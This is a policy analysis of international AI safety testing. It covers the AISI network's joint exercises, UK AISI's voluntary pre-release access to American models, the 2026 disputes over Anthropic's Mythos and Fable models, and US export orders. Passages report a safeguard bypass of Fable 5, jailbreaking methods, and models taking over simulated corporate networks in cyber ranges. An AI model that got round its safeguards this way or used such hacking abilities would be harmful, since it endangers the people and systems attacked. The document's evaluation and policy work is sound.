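When a model is open, each member can download its weights, run exactly the same version as its partners and publish what it finds. Members don't need the developer's cooperation, and the developer can't take back copies they have already downloaded. There are no company secrets to protect, so institutes with very different levels of security can work on the same model. The closed model in the third exercise is a partial exception, because its developer could in principle have cut off access.

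The joint exercises provide little evidence about the most dangerous models. None has covered a model before its release, when a bad result could still change the developer's plans. UK AISI does test unreleased models, but under its own agreements with companies. The network's Paris summary warns against treating the results as a sign of whether a model is safe to release. In the pilot, members wanted to learn about joint testing rather than about Llama, so they used two tests that they thought models had already largely mastered.

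The network has therefore mainly produced advice on method. Its *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is for outside evaluators who run existing tests and let software grade the answers. It recommends, for example, that they adjust their prompts on 70 to 80% of the questions and report results only from the rest, since otherwise they may tune the prompts to the test. It also recommends that they compare the automatic grader with human judgement on a sample and keep complete logs.

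This is useful advice for a new institute, but the network took 20 months to issue it, and it covers the easiest part of the field. The document leaves out agents, attempts to break safeguards, tests of how a model is inclined to behave, and studies of whether a model helps people do things they otherwise couldn't. Governments worried about catastrophic misuse would probably want guidance on those subjects first. UK AISI says that agents will get particular attention next.

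### Specialisation or free-riding

Adan and colleagues coded each member's role in each exercise. They distinguish authority over design (deciding what to test and how to score it) from authority over infrastructure (controlling the machines and access to models). The lead institutes had both kinds of authority in all three exercises. There is no record of Kenya or Canada running a model in any of them.

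Kenya's role grew. In the second exercise it annotated and analysed answers in Kiswahili, and in the third it also wrote ten new tasks about fraud, including phishing and impersonation. But those tasks ran on Singapore's platform and were scored by Singapore's own rules. Kenya was one of four non-lead members that contributed substantially to the design of the third exercise, and the only one of the four that did not run models.

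Kenya and Canada ran no tests, but they were not free-riding, because their annotators did substantial work. The second exercise used 699 prompts and two models, which produced up to about 1,400 answers per language to read and label. Generating answers is mostly automated, so the annotators may well have worked more hours than the members that reran a single language. The leads would also have found the annotation hard to do themselves. In the pilot, the American institute had tested 14 languages alone, including Swahili and Yoruba, and the members who discussed the results concluded that native speakers could have made the test fairer.

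Canada's case also suggests that poverty alone doesn't explain which members ran models. Canada is rich and could presumably have paid to run a model the size of Gemma, yet it translated, annotated and wrote analyses, much as Kenya did. That looks like an agreed division of work. But Adan and colleagues caution that public documents can't show whether either country chose its role, and that a report may omit the fact that a member ran a model. Settling the question would require knowing how many hours and how much money each member spent, and whether any offered to do more and was refused.

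The clearest free-riders are outside the network. Any government or company can read the reports and use the software without having translated any prompts. But this places almost no burden on the members, and the best-practice document is explicitly meant for outsiders too.

Dependence is a more serious concern than free-riding, because a member can do its full share of the work and still be unable to repeat the test alone. The network tested Hindi and Telugu without an Indian member, which suggests that a lead can find language skills elsewhere if it has to. But Kenya has no documented way of running its own fraud tasks. Chips are probably not the main obstacle, since small evaluations can need little compute. Adan and colleagues cite Sunbird AI, a Ugandan organisation that needed only about 20 hours of processor time for a study of speech recognition. Kenya's institute has a permanent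 team and a mandate lasting several years, but Adan and colleagues found no dedicated compute. Members can also use outside expertise to fill such gaps. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) names five outside research bodies and companies whose expertise it drew on.

Leaving most of the runs to one institute also makes mistakes harder to catch. The members found the errors in the pilot because three teams had run the same test separately. In the second exercise, only Australia and Japan repeated any of Singapore's work, in one language each. The common set-up saved time and made results easier to compare, but if everyone relies on one team's software, any bugs in it will affect everyone's tests.

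The third exercise went ahead without the United States, which gives a rough idea of what happens when a large member is absent. For one of the two hacking tests, the remaining nine members used a version that CAISI had written and published. Losing Singapore would disrupt the testing more, because its staff ran the tests in every language and wrote the annotation guides. But Moonshot is open source, and Australia, France, South Korea and the EU have all run models themselves, so the others could probably take over after some delay.

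### What the UK and US institutes have reason to share

The network would be more valuable to its smaller members if the British and American institutes passed on what they learn from companies. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, argues that the two institutes would gain from sharing some of it. If other countries adopted similar tests, British and American developers would face fewer conflicting demands and have less reason to move to wherever the rules are weakest. Better-informed partners could also take on part of the research and would be more likely to trust the two institutes.

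However, a developer that sees its secrets spread may stop cooperating. A leak could also help a rival state or a criminal, because the methods that bring out a model's dangerous abilities in a test can also work outside it. Thurnherr proposes that an institute ask whether a piece of information could advance AI capabilities or harm national security if it leaked, and whether it contains company secrets. If the answer to both is no, the institute should share it by default. If either answer is clearly yes, it should keep the information from the network, though it might still tell a trusted ally. It should decide unclear cases one by one.

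Under this scheme, evaluation standards and software such as Inspect go to everyone. Results from a released model, detailed testing methods and forecasts of future capabilities belong to a middle category. Results from an unreleased model and access to the model itself stay private. The network's public work so far falls almost entirely in the first category.

Thurnherr treats the two institutes alike because both are in countries with frontier AI companies, but UK AISI relies on the goodwill of foreign companies, so a breach of confidence would probably harm Britain more. The United States has an additional reason to share its standards, since other countries may adopt them. The best-practice document builds on American draft guidance. NIST (2026), the standards agency that houses CAISI, observed that the consensus reached in San Diego reflected much of CAISI's own work, and promised that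 CAISI would keep advocating for "U.S. interests" in the network. The spread of American standards is a private benefit of the kind Olson and Zeckhauser described.

The members have not settled what to share. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists the issue among those left open in San Diego. In 2026 the Canadian institute, through its parent department ISED, published *What information should AI evaluators share?*, which favours openness by default. Under its proposal, evaluators would withhold dangerous test questions and jailbreaking methods from the public, but could send the methods securely to trusted bodies, such as the network's members. This allows more sharing than Thurnherr's case-by-case approach. Canada's position is not surprising, since it would probably receive more of this material than it supplied.

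### Changing the network's structure

Britain currently coordinates the network and the leads organise each exercise, but there is no known rule for what members must contribute. A permanent secretariat could maintain the test data, software and records if Britain lost interest or cut its budget. But it would need money and a host, and Britain may prefer to remain coordinator because the role gives it influence over the methods.

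Standing working groups could give smaller members authority over a subject. Adan and colleagues recommend that each participant lead at least one family of tasks, including the scoring, and have its own access to the model. Kenya, for instance, would then decide what counts as a pass on its own fraud tasks. But different leads would make different choices, and the pilot showed that even small choices can change a score by several points. A working group could set its own tasks and pass criteria but run the tasks on shared software.

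The argument for joint funding is that authority is of little use to a member that can't afford to exercise it. Adan and colleagues call for multi-year funding and dedicated compute instead of support that ends with each project. Money for reliable grading in Kiswahili would probably improve the network's tests more than the same amount spent on another English evaluation. Members would probably agree more readily to joint funding if it covered only the cost of expansion.

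Tiered membership would matter mainly if the network began to handle sensitive information. An inner tier of institutes with secure systems and trained staff could exchange sensitive results, while all ten members continued to share methods and run public exercises. The objection is that this would formalize the existing inequality. Outer-tier members would keep translating and annotating for tests that others had designed, and would miss the experience they needed to join the inner tier.

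Supporters of tiers can reply that the inequality exists anyway. Without an inner tier, the British and American institutes can still share sensitive results privately with allies they trust, and the other members will have no say in who qualifies. Published entry conditions would give those members something to work towards. This reply is fair if a member can meet the conditions by its own efforts, such as securing its computers and training its staff, but poor if it has to be home to a frontier developer. Even a well-designed inner tier would depend on developers' consent, since an institute that tests a model under a confidentiality agreement can't share the results without it.

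## The UK institute's access to American models

Much of UK AISI's value to its partners comes from testing American models before their release. The institute cannot compel access to these models, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that giving it that power would take legislation.

### What the companies provide

The institute has agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers, and a research memorandum with Google DeepMind. AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes the work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary and intended both to inform governments about the risks of new models and to help developers strengthen their safeguards. That help partly explains why a company would agree, since few people are good at breaking AI safeguards and the institute employs some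 of them. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the institute's pre-release tests with finding dozens of vulnerabilities.

Pre-release access lets the UK's AI Security Institute test a model while the developer can still change it. In some tests the safeguards are off, so evaluators can measure what the model can do, including tasks the safeguards would block. The institute argues that state evaluators are better placed than others to assess national security risks.

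The institute's access does not cover how companies train their top models, and it gives the institute no power to stop a release. The version it tests may also differ from the one the public gets. After a test published in December 2026, OpenAI said the institute had used a pre-release version and that the released model had stricter safeguards, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*.

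Outsiders often can't tell which models the institute has tested. In January 2026 the government was asked in a parliamentary question whether the institute had received the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta before their release. Narayan replied that the government gives no "running commentary" on this, for commercial and security reasons (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). If the institute publishes nothing about a model, a partner government can't know whether the institute found nothing, couldn't publish its findings or never had the model.

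Even a good test may not lead to a safer product. The MP Anneliese Dodds complained in the Commons in May 2026 that the institute's pre-release analysis had not prevented xAI's Grok from producing over 3 million sexualised images, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*. Her remark doesn't establish that the institute had tested that version of Grok, and if it had, it could only have advised xAI.

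### The evaluations of Mythos and Fable

In April 2026 the institute tested Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with unusual skill at hacking, on a simulated company network called The Last Ones. The model completed all 32 steps needed to take over the network in three of ten attempts. With so few attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%, but an attacker who can keep trying needs only one success. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* notes that the network was small and weakly defended, so the result was better evidence about poorly protected organisations than well-protected ones.

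Kendall said that many countries were "extremely interested" in learning from the institute's work, and ARY News reports that she named France, Germany and Canada as possible partners. She added that working with them should not weaken Britain's relationship with the United States. Jones (2026) reports in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that finance ministers and central bankers held crisis meetings about the model. No other government body outside the United States had received Mythos for safety testing, so the British results were probably the best independent evidence these officials had.

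In June, Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class for general use, with added safeguards against misuse. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that a minister told the House of Lords that UK AISI was among the very few bodies to receive both models before their release, and that it had used this access to identify risks. The institute's test of Fable 5's safeguards was brief. Three days after the launch, the US government issued the export order that cut off foreign access, partly because of a reported way to bypass the safeguards. A short test before release can find weaknesses but can't show that none remain, and many more people look for them after release.

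### The dispute over Mythos 5.1

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 for approved partners only. The following week, the Financial Times reported that UK AISI had not received the model for pre-release testing, the first time Anthropic had left the institute out (Minval Politika, *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*). A British government source told the newspaper that security officials feared this was the start of a trend. Some officials suspected Anthropic had acted at the US administration's request, but had no confirmation.

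Anthropic declined to comment. It had already written in its launch post that the model was "only available to a set of US organisations" and that it was working with the US government to expand access to partners in the US and abroad. Bloomberg reported, in a story carried by NDTV Profit, that Anthropic gave the institute no explanation.

The British government did not deny the story, but a Cabinet Office spokesperson said the institute still worked closely with Anthropic and had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, then acknowledged in a letter to a parliamentary committee that it lacked access.

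Politico reported the White House request on 24 September, and a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. According to Mint, the stated reason was that the administration wanted to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models. Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, two days before Politico's report (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*).

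Bloomberg called the request a change of policy, but a senior US official told Politico that the same policy applied to every new frontier model. The official's account has some support in RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, which describes a June executive order that envisaged a voluntary preview for the US government before any other "trusted partner" saw a model. Britain's early test of Astra fits such a policy if American testers had already finished with that model.

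On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed its decision after lobbying by Narayan. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) reports that the restored access covers unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. According to Reuters' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*, spokespeople for Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to questions, but Narayan confirmed the change the next day. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access returned after 17 days. They count from Politico's report, and 40 days had passed since the launch of Mythos 5.1.

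The main facts are well supported. De Zoete's letter shows that the institute did not have the model, and Anthropic's post that only American organisations did. An American official and a British official each confirmed the White House request, though both were anonymous.

The link between the request and Anthropic's decision is less certain. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* says that the request led Anthropic to withhold Mythos 5.1, and the company's remark about working with the US government fits that account. But Politico's report appeared more than three weeks after the launch and does not establish when the White House first made the request. Anthropic may instead have withheld the model because it expected an objection after what happened in June.

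It is also unclear whether the American organisations with access were doing the same job as UK AISI. ITPro, citing the Financial Times, calls them "similar", but also says access was restricted to organisations in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for approved partners. Jones describes the users as security professionals and life scientists. A company that uses Mythos 5.1 to find vulnerabilities in its own software isn't evaluating the model. Narayan's October announcement didn't settle whether the institute would get Mythos 5.1, because he promised only tests of "the latest generation of models".

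In early September the institute could still test Astra while Anthropic held back Mythos 5.1, but the White House request covered both companies. The institute's only remaining alternative was to test models that anyone can download. It found that the leading open models match the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Without any early access, the institute could therefore study a given level of hacking ability only about half a year after closed models reached it, when criminals could also download models with that ability.

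### Voluntary agreements

Under a voluntary agreement, the developer can withdraw access at any time, and the US government can press it to do so. A developer that withdraws loses expert help with its safeguards and some goodwill in London. In September, the visible harm to Anthropic was a week or two of bad publicity. Defying the White House could have harmed it much more, since the June order had forced it to take its best models off the market for several weeks.

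Most of the harm from a withdrawal of access falls on Britain, and its officials had anticipated the danger. In July the Commons science committee warned that even allies could cut the country off from critical technologies, according to MLex's *AI sector in UK needs sovereign strategy to avoid tech cutoff* (2026). The Financial Times reported in August that the Cabinet Office had ordered an urgent assessment of the risk of losing access. Still, the White House reversed its decision, which suggests that it placed some value on British goodwill or British testing.

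The US institute, CAISI, also works through voluntary agreements. In August 2024, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute, it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to major new models before and after their release. It also has a research agreement with Scale AI, which builds tests for AI models. By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. American developers are formally as free to refuse CAISSI as they are to refuse the British institute. But similarly worded agreements give the United States much firmer access, because the US government can restrict those companies' exports.

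### A legal power to evaluate

Article 92 of the EU's AI Act gives the European Commission a power that Britain lacks. The Commission can evaluate a general-purpose AI model, or appoint independent experts to do so, when documents from the company are not enough to establish whether the company has complied with the Act. It can also do so to investigate a systemic risk, meaning a danger on the scale of the whole European market. The Commission can demand access through the company's usual interface or by other technical means, including source code.

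Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to fine a company that refuses. The maximum is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €50 billion could be fined €1.5 billion. The company would have to stop offering the model in Europe to escape the obligation. Ending cooperation is therefore far more expensive than under a voluntary agreement.

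However, the power would probably not have helped with Mythos 5.1. The Act covers models that a company places on the European market, and Anthropic had offered that model only to American organisations. The power also suits investigations better than routine testing before release, because a developer can launch a model first and be evaluated later. The Act only recommends that large developers use outside evaluators, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*.

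The Commission's power to fine is only a few months old, so there is little experience to judge it by. A large fine on an American company would probably cause a dispute with the US government, which may make the Commission reluctant to impose one. If a US export order forbade what the Commission demanded, the company would presumably obey its own government. Britain could pass a similar law, but a developer would lose less by leaving the British market than by leaving the European one.

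### Evaluators inside the companies

An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works within a company with access similar to an employee's. In September 2026 more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter that sets out five conditions:

1. Evaluators should be independent. They should have no other significant business with the company, and their pay should not depend on what they find.
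2. Each company should embed several organisations with different expertise, and let them say where they disagree.
3. Evaluators should be able to publish their methods, findings and terms of access, after a time-limited process for removing sensitive details.
4. The company should not be able to punish them for unflattering conclusions, and their funding should survive such conclusions.
5. They should have the same access as the company's own senior staff who assess risks.

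The fifth condition would largely fill the biggest gap in UK AISI's access, because it would let evaluators examine how a company trains its models. The fourth is the most relevant to the risk of a company withdrawing access. A company could still end the arrangement, but it would be harder to do so quietly if the evaluator had secure funding and the right to publish. The letter calls for such conditions to be codified and enforced, and until that happens they depend on each company's consent.

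Practice has fallen short so far. NPR reports that in mid-September Anthropic announced the first embedded partnership, with the consulting firm Accenture, which also has a business relationship with Anthropic promoting its tools to companies. If that business is significant, the arrangement fails the first condition. Outside evaluators without embedded access have even less bargaining power. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' biological abilities, agreed to five working days with Astra before its release but got four. According to the standard it follows, at least 20 are often necessary. METR, another evaluation non-profit, has disclosed that its access to unreleased models gives it a reason to stay on good terms with the companies.

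Embedding evaluators also gives foreign governments limited protection. Those governments would benefit mainly from what the evaluators published, and the US government could still intervene. The June order applied to foreign nationals working at American AI companies, so a British evaluator inside Anthropic would presumably have lost access too. Deeper access also creates security risks. *Secure third party access to frontier AI* (2026) sets out a matrix of access levels and risks for closed models and describes ways to reduce the risks.

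Of the three arrangements, only voluntary agreements have regularly given a foreign government access to models before their release, but they are also the easiest to end. A legal power is probably worth having as a fallback for models already on sale, though it could not replace early access.

### Relying on one institute's findings

The institute's December 2026 test shows what a partner would need to check its work. The institute had built Zero Energy, a simulated network, with help from the American security company SpecterOps. The network had much stronger defences than The Last Ones and no planted route for an attacker. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the research systems in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median run of GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened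 cyber range* (2026).

At that price, ten more runs would cost less than $2,000, but a partner would also need the network and the same access to the models, which are harder to get. RFJ's *OpenAI pulvérise un test de cybersécurité ultra difficile* (2026) reports that the network took five months to design, build and secure. OpenAI supplied the models without their usual cyber safeguards, so a partner that buys ordinary access can't reproduce the test even if it has the network.

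The institute could give its partners a copy of Zero Energy, but a test becomes less useful when it is widely shared. Max Fenkell of Scale AI told FedScoop that governments need tests of their own because models "overfit" to widely distributed ones, learning the particular test without gaining the general ability. His company builds such tests, so he has an interest in saying this, but the problem is real. Each additional copy makes the result easier for outsiders to check but also makes the test more likely to leak.

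Partners that don't repeat a test should at least read the full report. The press widely reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had solved Zero Energy in a little over five hours. That was presumably its fastest run, since the median was about three times as long. The institute also disclosed that the network had no human defenders, that one of Windows' main protections was off, and that a router fault had given the models a better starting position than the institute intended. Its openness about the fault is a reason to trust it, but the fault also shows that even a well-funded team can make a mistake in its most important test.

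Partners can generally rely more on a model's success in a test than on its failure. One sound demonstration that a model can break into a network is enough to establish the danger, whereas a model that fails might have succeeded with more time or better tools. The institute warned in July that lower-budget tests may understate the risks, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). The institute describes the Zero Energy results as a lower bound.

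A partner with a small budget could therefore act on the institute's warnings without repeating the tests, and save its money for checking reassuring results. It might start by testing safeguards in its own languages on the released model. This doesn't solve the access problem, since a partner that relies entirely on UK AISI would have received no early results on Mythos 5.1 either.

### What bilateral agreements commit

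On 12 November 2026 Britain and Norway signed a statement on AI. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* commits the ministers to "explore collaboration" on computing infrastructure, defence, security and international governance. UK AISI and its counterpart, AI Norway, are to share best practice in testing and knowledge of what advanced systems can do.

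The statement contains no budget or timetable and doesn't promise access to models or particular test results. All cooperation depends on each country's laws, policies and available resources. The statement creates no legal rights or obligations, so Britain isn't legally required to send Norway anything, and Norway isn't required to provide the clean energy or computing sites it could contribute.

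Such a text can still be useful because it gives officials in both countries a mandate to work together. Britain could also promise little more, since sharing unreleased models or confidential results would need the developers' consent. According to the AI Security Institute, a May 2026 agreement with the Australian institute goes slightly further by covering research findings as well as best practice.

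The agreement the British and American institutes signed in April 2024 was much more ambitious. The AI Security Institute lists joint tests, shared research, staff transfers and shared access to models among the agreement's aims. The agreement did not prevent the September 2026 request, which came from a White House office that was not a party to it.

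## The June 2026 order that cut off foreign access to Anthropic's models

Three months before the White House asked developers to hold models back from UK AISI, the US Commerce Department barred foreigners from Anthropic's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered evaluators, as well as foreign companies and agencies that Anthropic had just invited to use Mythos to find security flaws in their own software.

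### Sharing a model that finds flaws

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker can use to steal data or take over a machine. Defenders can repair the flaw if they find it first, but otherwise an attacker can exploit it until somebody notices. A model that is good at finding flaws can therefore help either side, and it helps defenders most when they get access to it early.

In April 2026 Anthropic judged Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release and offered it only to selected defenders. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives examples of the software flaws the model had found. One, in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, had gone unnoticed for 27 years and let an attacker crash any machine running the system. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tests had run five million times without catching it. The maintainers have fixed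 both.

Anyone who installs the updates benefits from these repairs, but a hospital network or power company that runs its own code gains much less, because someone has to run the model on that code to find its flaws. Foreign defenders couldn't rely only on what American companies found, so they wanted their own access.

The eleven launch partners included Amazon's cloud business, Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations also got the model. Anthropic promised up to $100 million of free use, after which partners would pay $25 per million input tokens (word fragments) and $125 per million output tokens. Partners were to use the model to secure important systems and to share what they learned "to the extent they're able", a very loose requirement.

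By early June the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). On 2 June the company said it would admit about 150 more organisations, based in more than 15 countries, once each met its security requirements. It looked for organisations whose software many others rely on, and estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people.

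Anthropic did not name the newcomers. Bug's *Anthropic proširuje pristup modelu Mythos, dolazi i u Europu* repeats a Financial Times list of 14 countries: Canada, Australia, New Zealand, India, Japan, South Korea and eight in Europe. The list also includes NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency. Information Age's *Anthropic gives Mythos AI to Australia's cyber defenders* reports that Australia's signals intelligence agency welcomed the inclusion of the Australian government and private companies.

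Foreign access already depended on Washington at this stage. HWSW's *Az EU is hozzáférhet az Anthropic Mythoshoz* reports, citing CNBC, that Anthropic had to ask the US government for special permission to admit the EU. On the same day as the expansion, President Trump signed the executive order asking developers to show the government their strongest models before release.

### From the launch to the withdrawal of the order

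Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both used the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few Glasswing partners.

At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving either model to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, Americans included. Its other models stayed available.

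Two weeks later Lutnick allowed some organisations to use Mythos 5 again. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that there were more than 100, all American. The exemption also covered their foreign employees, so a French engineer at one of them could use Mythos 5 while the French government could not.

On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the order. Accounts of its effect differ, partly because ending the legal ban did not by itself restore access. S&P Global describes a partial reversal, but Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes Lutnick's announcement that exports of both models no longer required a licence. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July, while Mythos 5 returned first to the approved American organisations. Anthropic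 was still coordinating with the government about the other Glasswing partners in the US and abroad.

The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models* quotes Lutnick's list of three commitments by Anthropic. The company would look for and address security risks in the models, report malicious activity to the US government, and work with it on standards and releases for these and future models. Anthropic's account adds early access for government testers, staff to work alongside them and a "significant compute allocation". The company had also trained a filter that blocked the reported bypass in over 99% of cases but also refused more harmless requests. Neither list includes nationality checks or any assurance for foreign partners.

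### The security case and Anthropic's reply

Lutnick said he feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to a Reuters report carried by Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. A senior White House official told Politico that export controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us", according to IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. Semafor also reports US concern that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China, apparently a reference to a South Korean telecommunications provider.

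In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said the government had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, which amounted to asking the model to read a particular set of code and fix the flaws. Anthropic argued that no developer can yet make a model impossible to trick, so holding every developer to that standard would stop all new releases. It also objected to the procedure, accepting that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but under a law with a fair and transparent process.

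Anthropic later tested eight less capable models on the one attack that Fable 5 had demonstrated in Amazon's report. All eight could produce it, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. This is strong evidence that the bypass exposed nothing new, though it comes from a company with a lot of money at stake. The government's case is harder to judge because, according to Anthropic, Lutnick's letter gave no details of the security concern.

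The two sides were partly arguing about different risks. A way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards can't explain the restriction on Mythos 5, which already had fewer safeguards. The fear that a partner might let China use Mythos 5 could explain it, but Anthropic's tests of weaker models don't address that risk.

### Whether access is an export

Lutnick relied on a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and on a rule about exports to military intelligence users in certain countries. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls it unprecedented to use these grounds against every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose.

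A more basic problem is that a foreign user who sends Fable 5 a question gets an answer but never receives the model's weights. In three published opinions between 2009 and 2014, the Commerce Department had treated remote use of software as a service, not an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues against a possible defence, that a rival can extract the technology by training its own model on enough of the answers. Engineers can also reconstruct source code from a finished program, with difficulty, yet the rules don't count giving such a program to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

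An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, and Lutnick withdrew the order a week later. Legal doubts may not prevent another such order. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told Congress in July that such letters don't need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments. He added that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the executive order, according to S&P Global (2026). The executive order calls its pathway voluntary, but a developer that saw what happened to Anthropic may not feel free to decline.

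### What foreign partners lost

The EU lost access to Mythos days after Anthropic offered it, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). It is less clear how much other partners lost. The order named only Mythos 5 and Fable 5, so organisations already using Mythos Preview may have kept it and lost only an improved version.

The order did not exempt foreign evaluators. UK AISI had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, but if it was still using either model on 12 June, it would have lost access along with everyone else. An evaluator without access can't examine newly reported weaknesses, even when one of them is the reason for the cut-off.

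Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) describes allies' cyber capabilities as "stunted by the loss" but gives no example of a successful attack or a delayed repair. The claim is plausible but unproven. Such harm is hard to detect because nobody can list the flaws defenders would have found in those weeks.

DiMolfetta (2026), in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*, reports that the disruption extended beyond foreign users to parts of the National Security Agency, the main US signals intelligence service, which also lost access to the model. Anthropic's separate dispute with the Pentagon may have contributed to the NSA's loss of access.

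Partners could still use Claude Opus 4.8, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), though the law firm advised companies to check that a substitute suited their systems before switching. They could also turn to OpenAI. Bug describes OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as similar in ability to Mythos, and HWSW reports that the company had already been working with the EU for a month on access to defensive tools.

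But OpenAI is subject to the same government. On 26 June, at the administration's request, it limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. The government had approved these partners, according to *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026). OpenAI called the limit a short-term step, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers". A foreign defender could replace Mythos 5 with an older American model, but not with OpenAI's newest one.

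### How an order about China reached allies

Allies lost access because the order covered all foreigners and Anthropic couldn't tell its users apart. Nothing in the stated reasons suggests that the United States wanted to weaken British or European defences. A partner can therefore lose access without having quarrelled with the main supplier or its government. Good relations with Washington reduce the risk of deliberate exclusion but offer less protection against a hurried order about someone else.

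Anthropic's inability to check nationality may have helped foreign users, because the shutdown also hit Americans and gave them their own reasons to want it over. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including leaders at Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions. Once the government could restore access selectively, it began with American organisations.

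Developers now have a reason to build nationality checks, and Greenberg Traurig advises developers' customers to consider similar controls. With these checks, a future order could cut off foreign users without affecting American ones. That would cause less disruption, but fewer Americans would push to have the order lifted, so it might last longer.

### Why a short interruption still matters

The order lasted 18 days, which is some reason to think the risk is small. Partners still had older models, and Anthropic says the bottleneck in security is now checking and repairing flaws, not finding them. A company with hundreds of known flaws could have spent those weeks repairing them without any new model.

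The order lasted 18 days, but some partners may have gone without access for longer. European officials had expected Mythos in early June. The News International's *EU cybersecurity agency granted access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 model for testing* (2026) reported that the European Commission confirmed ENISA's access to Mythos 5 on 10 September, 90 days after the order. ENISA may have received access well before then, so 90 days is an upper limit on its wait after the order.

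Even a short delay uses up part of the defenders' head start. In early June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within six to twelve months, possibly without safeguards. If it takes them six months, an 18-day delay would use up about a tenth of the head start and a 90-day delay about half. The forecast is uncertain, and a defender with a good substitute would lose less.

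Nobody knew in mid-June that the order would end so soon. A bank or health service had to decide whether to wait, move its work to another model or hire more people, any of which could have been expensive. The same problem returned in September, when the White House request concerned UK AISI. Two interruptions in four months make it unwise to plan on uninterrupted access, though they are too few to estimate a rate.

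### Making access harder to withdraw

A guaranteed-access agreement would need promises from both the developer and the US government. Anthropic can promise to keep serving a partner, but it would have to stop if American law required it to. A government promise not to interfere wouldn't oblige Anthropic to offer its best model at an affordable price.

The government's promise could take the form of an exemption list like the one in Lutnick's letter of 26 June, which exempted certain organisations from the licence requirement. An agreement could put allied AI institutes and infrastructure operators on such a list before any emergency. But Axios reports that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", and a guarantee on those terms would be worth little. It would be worth more if the government had to give reasons for removing an organisation and consult that organisation's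 government first.

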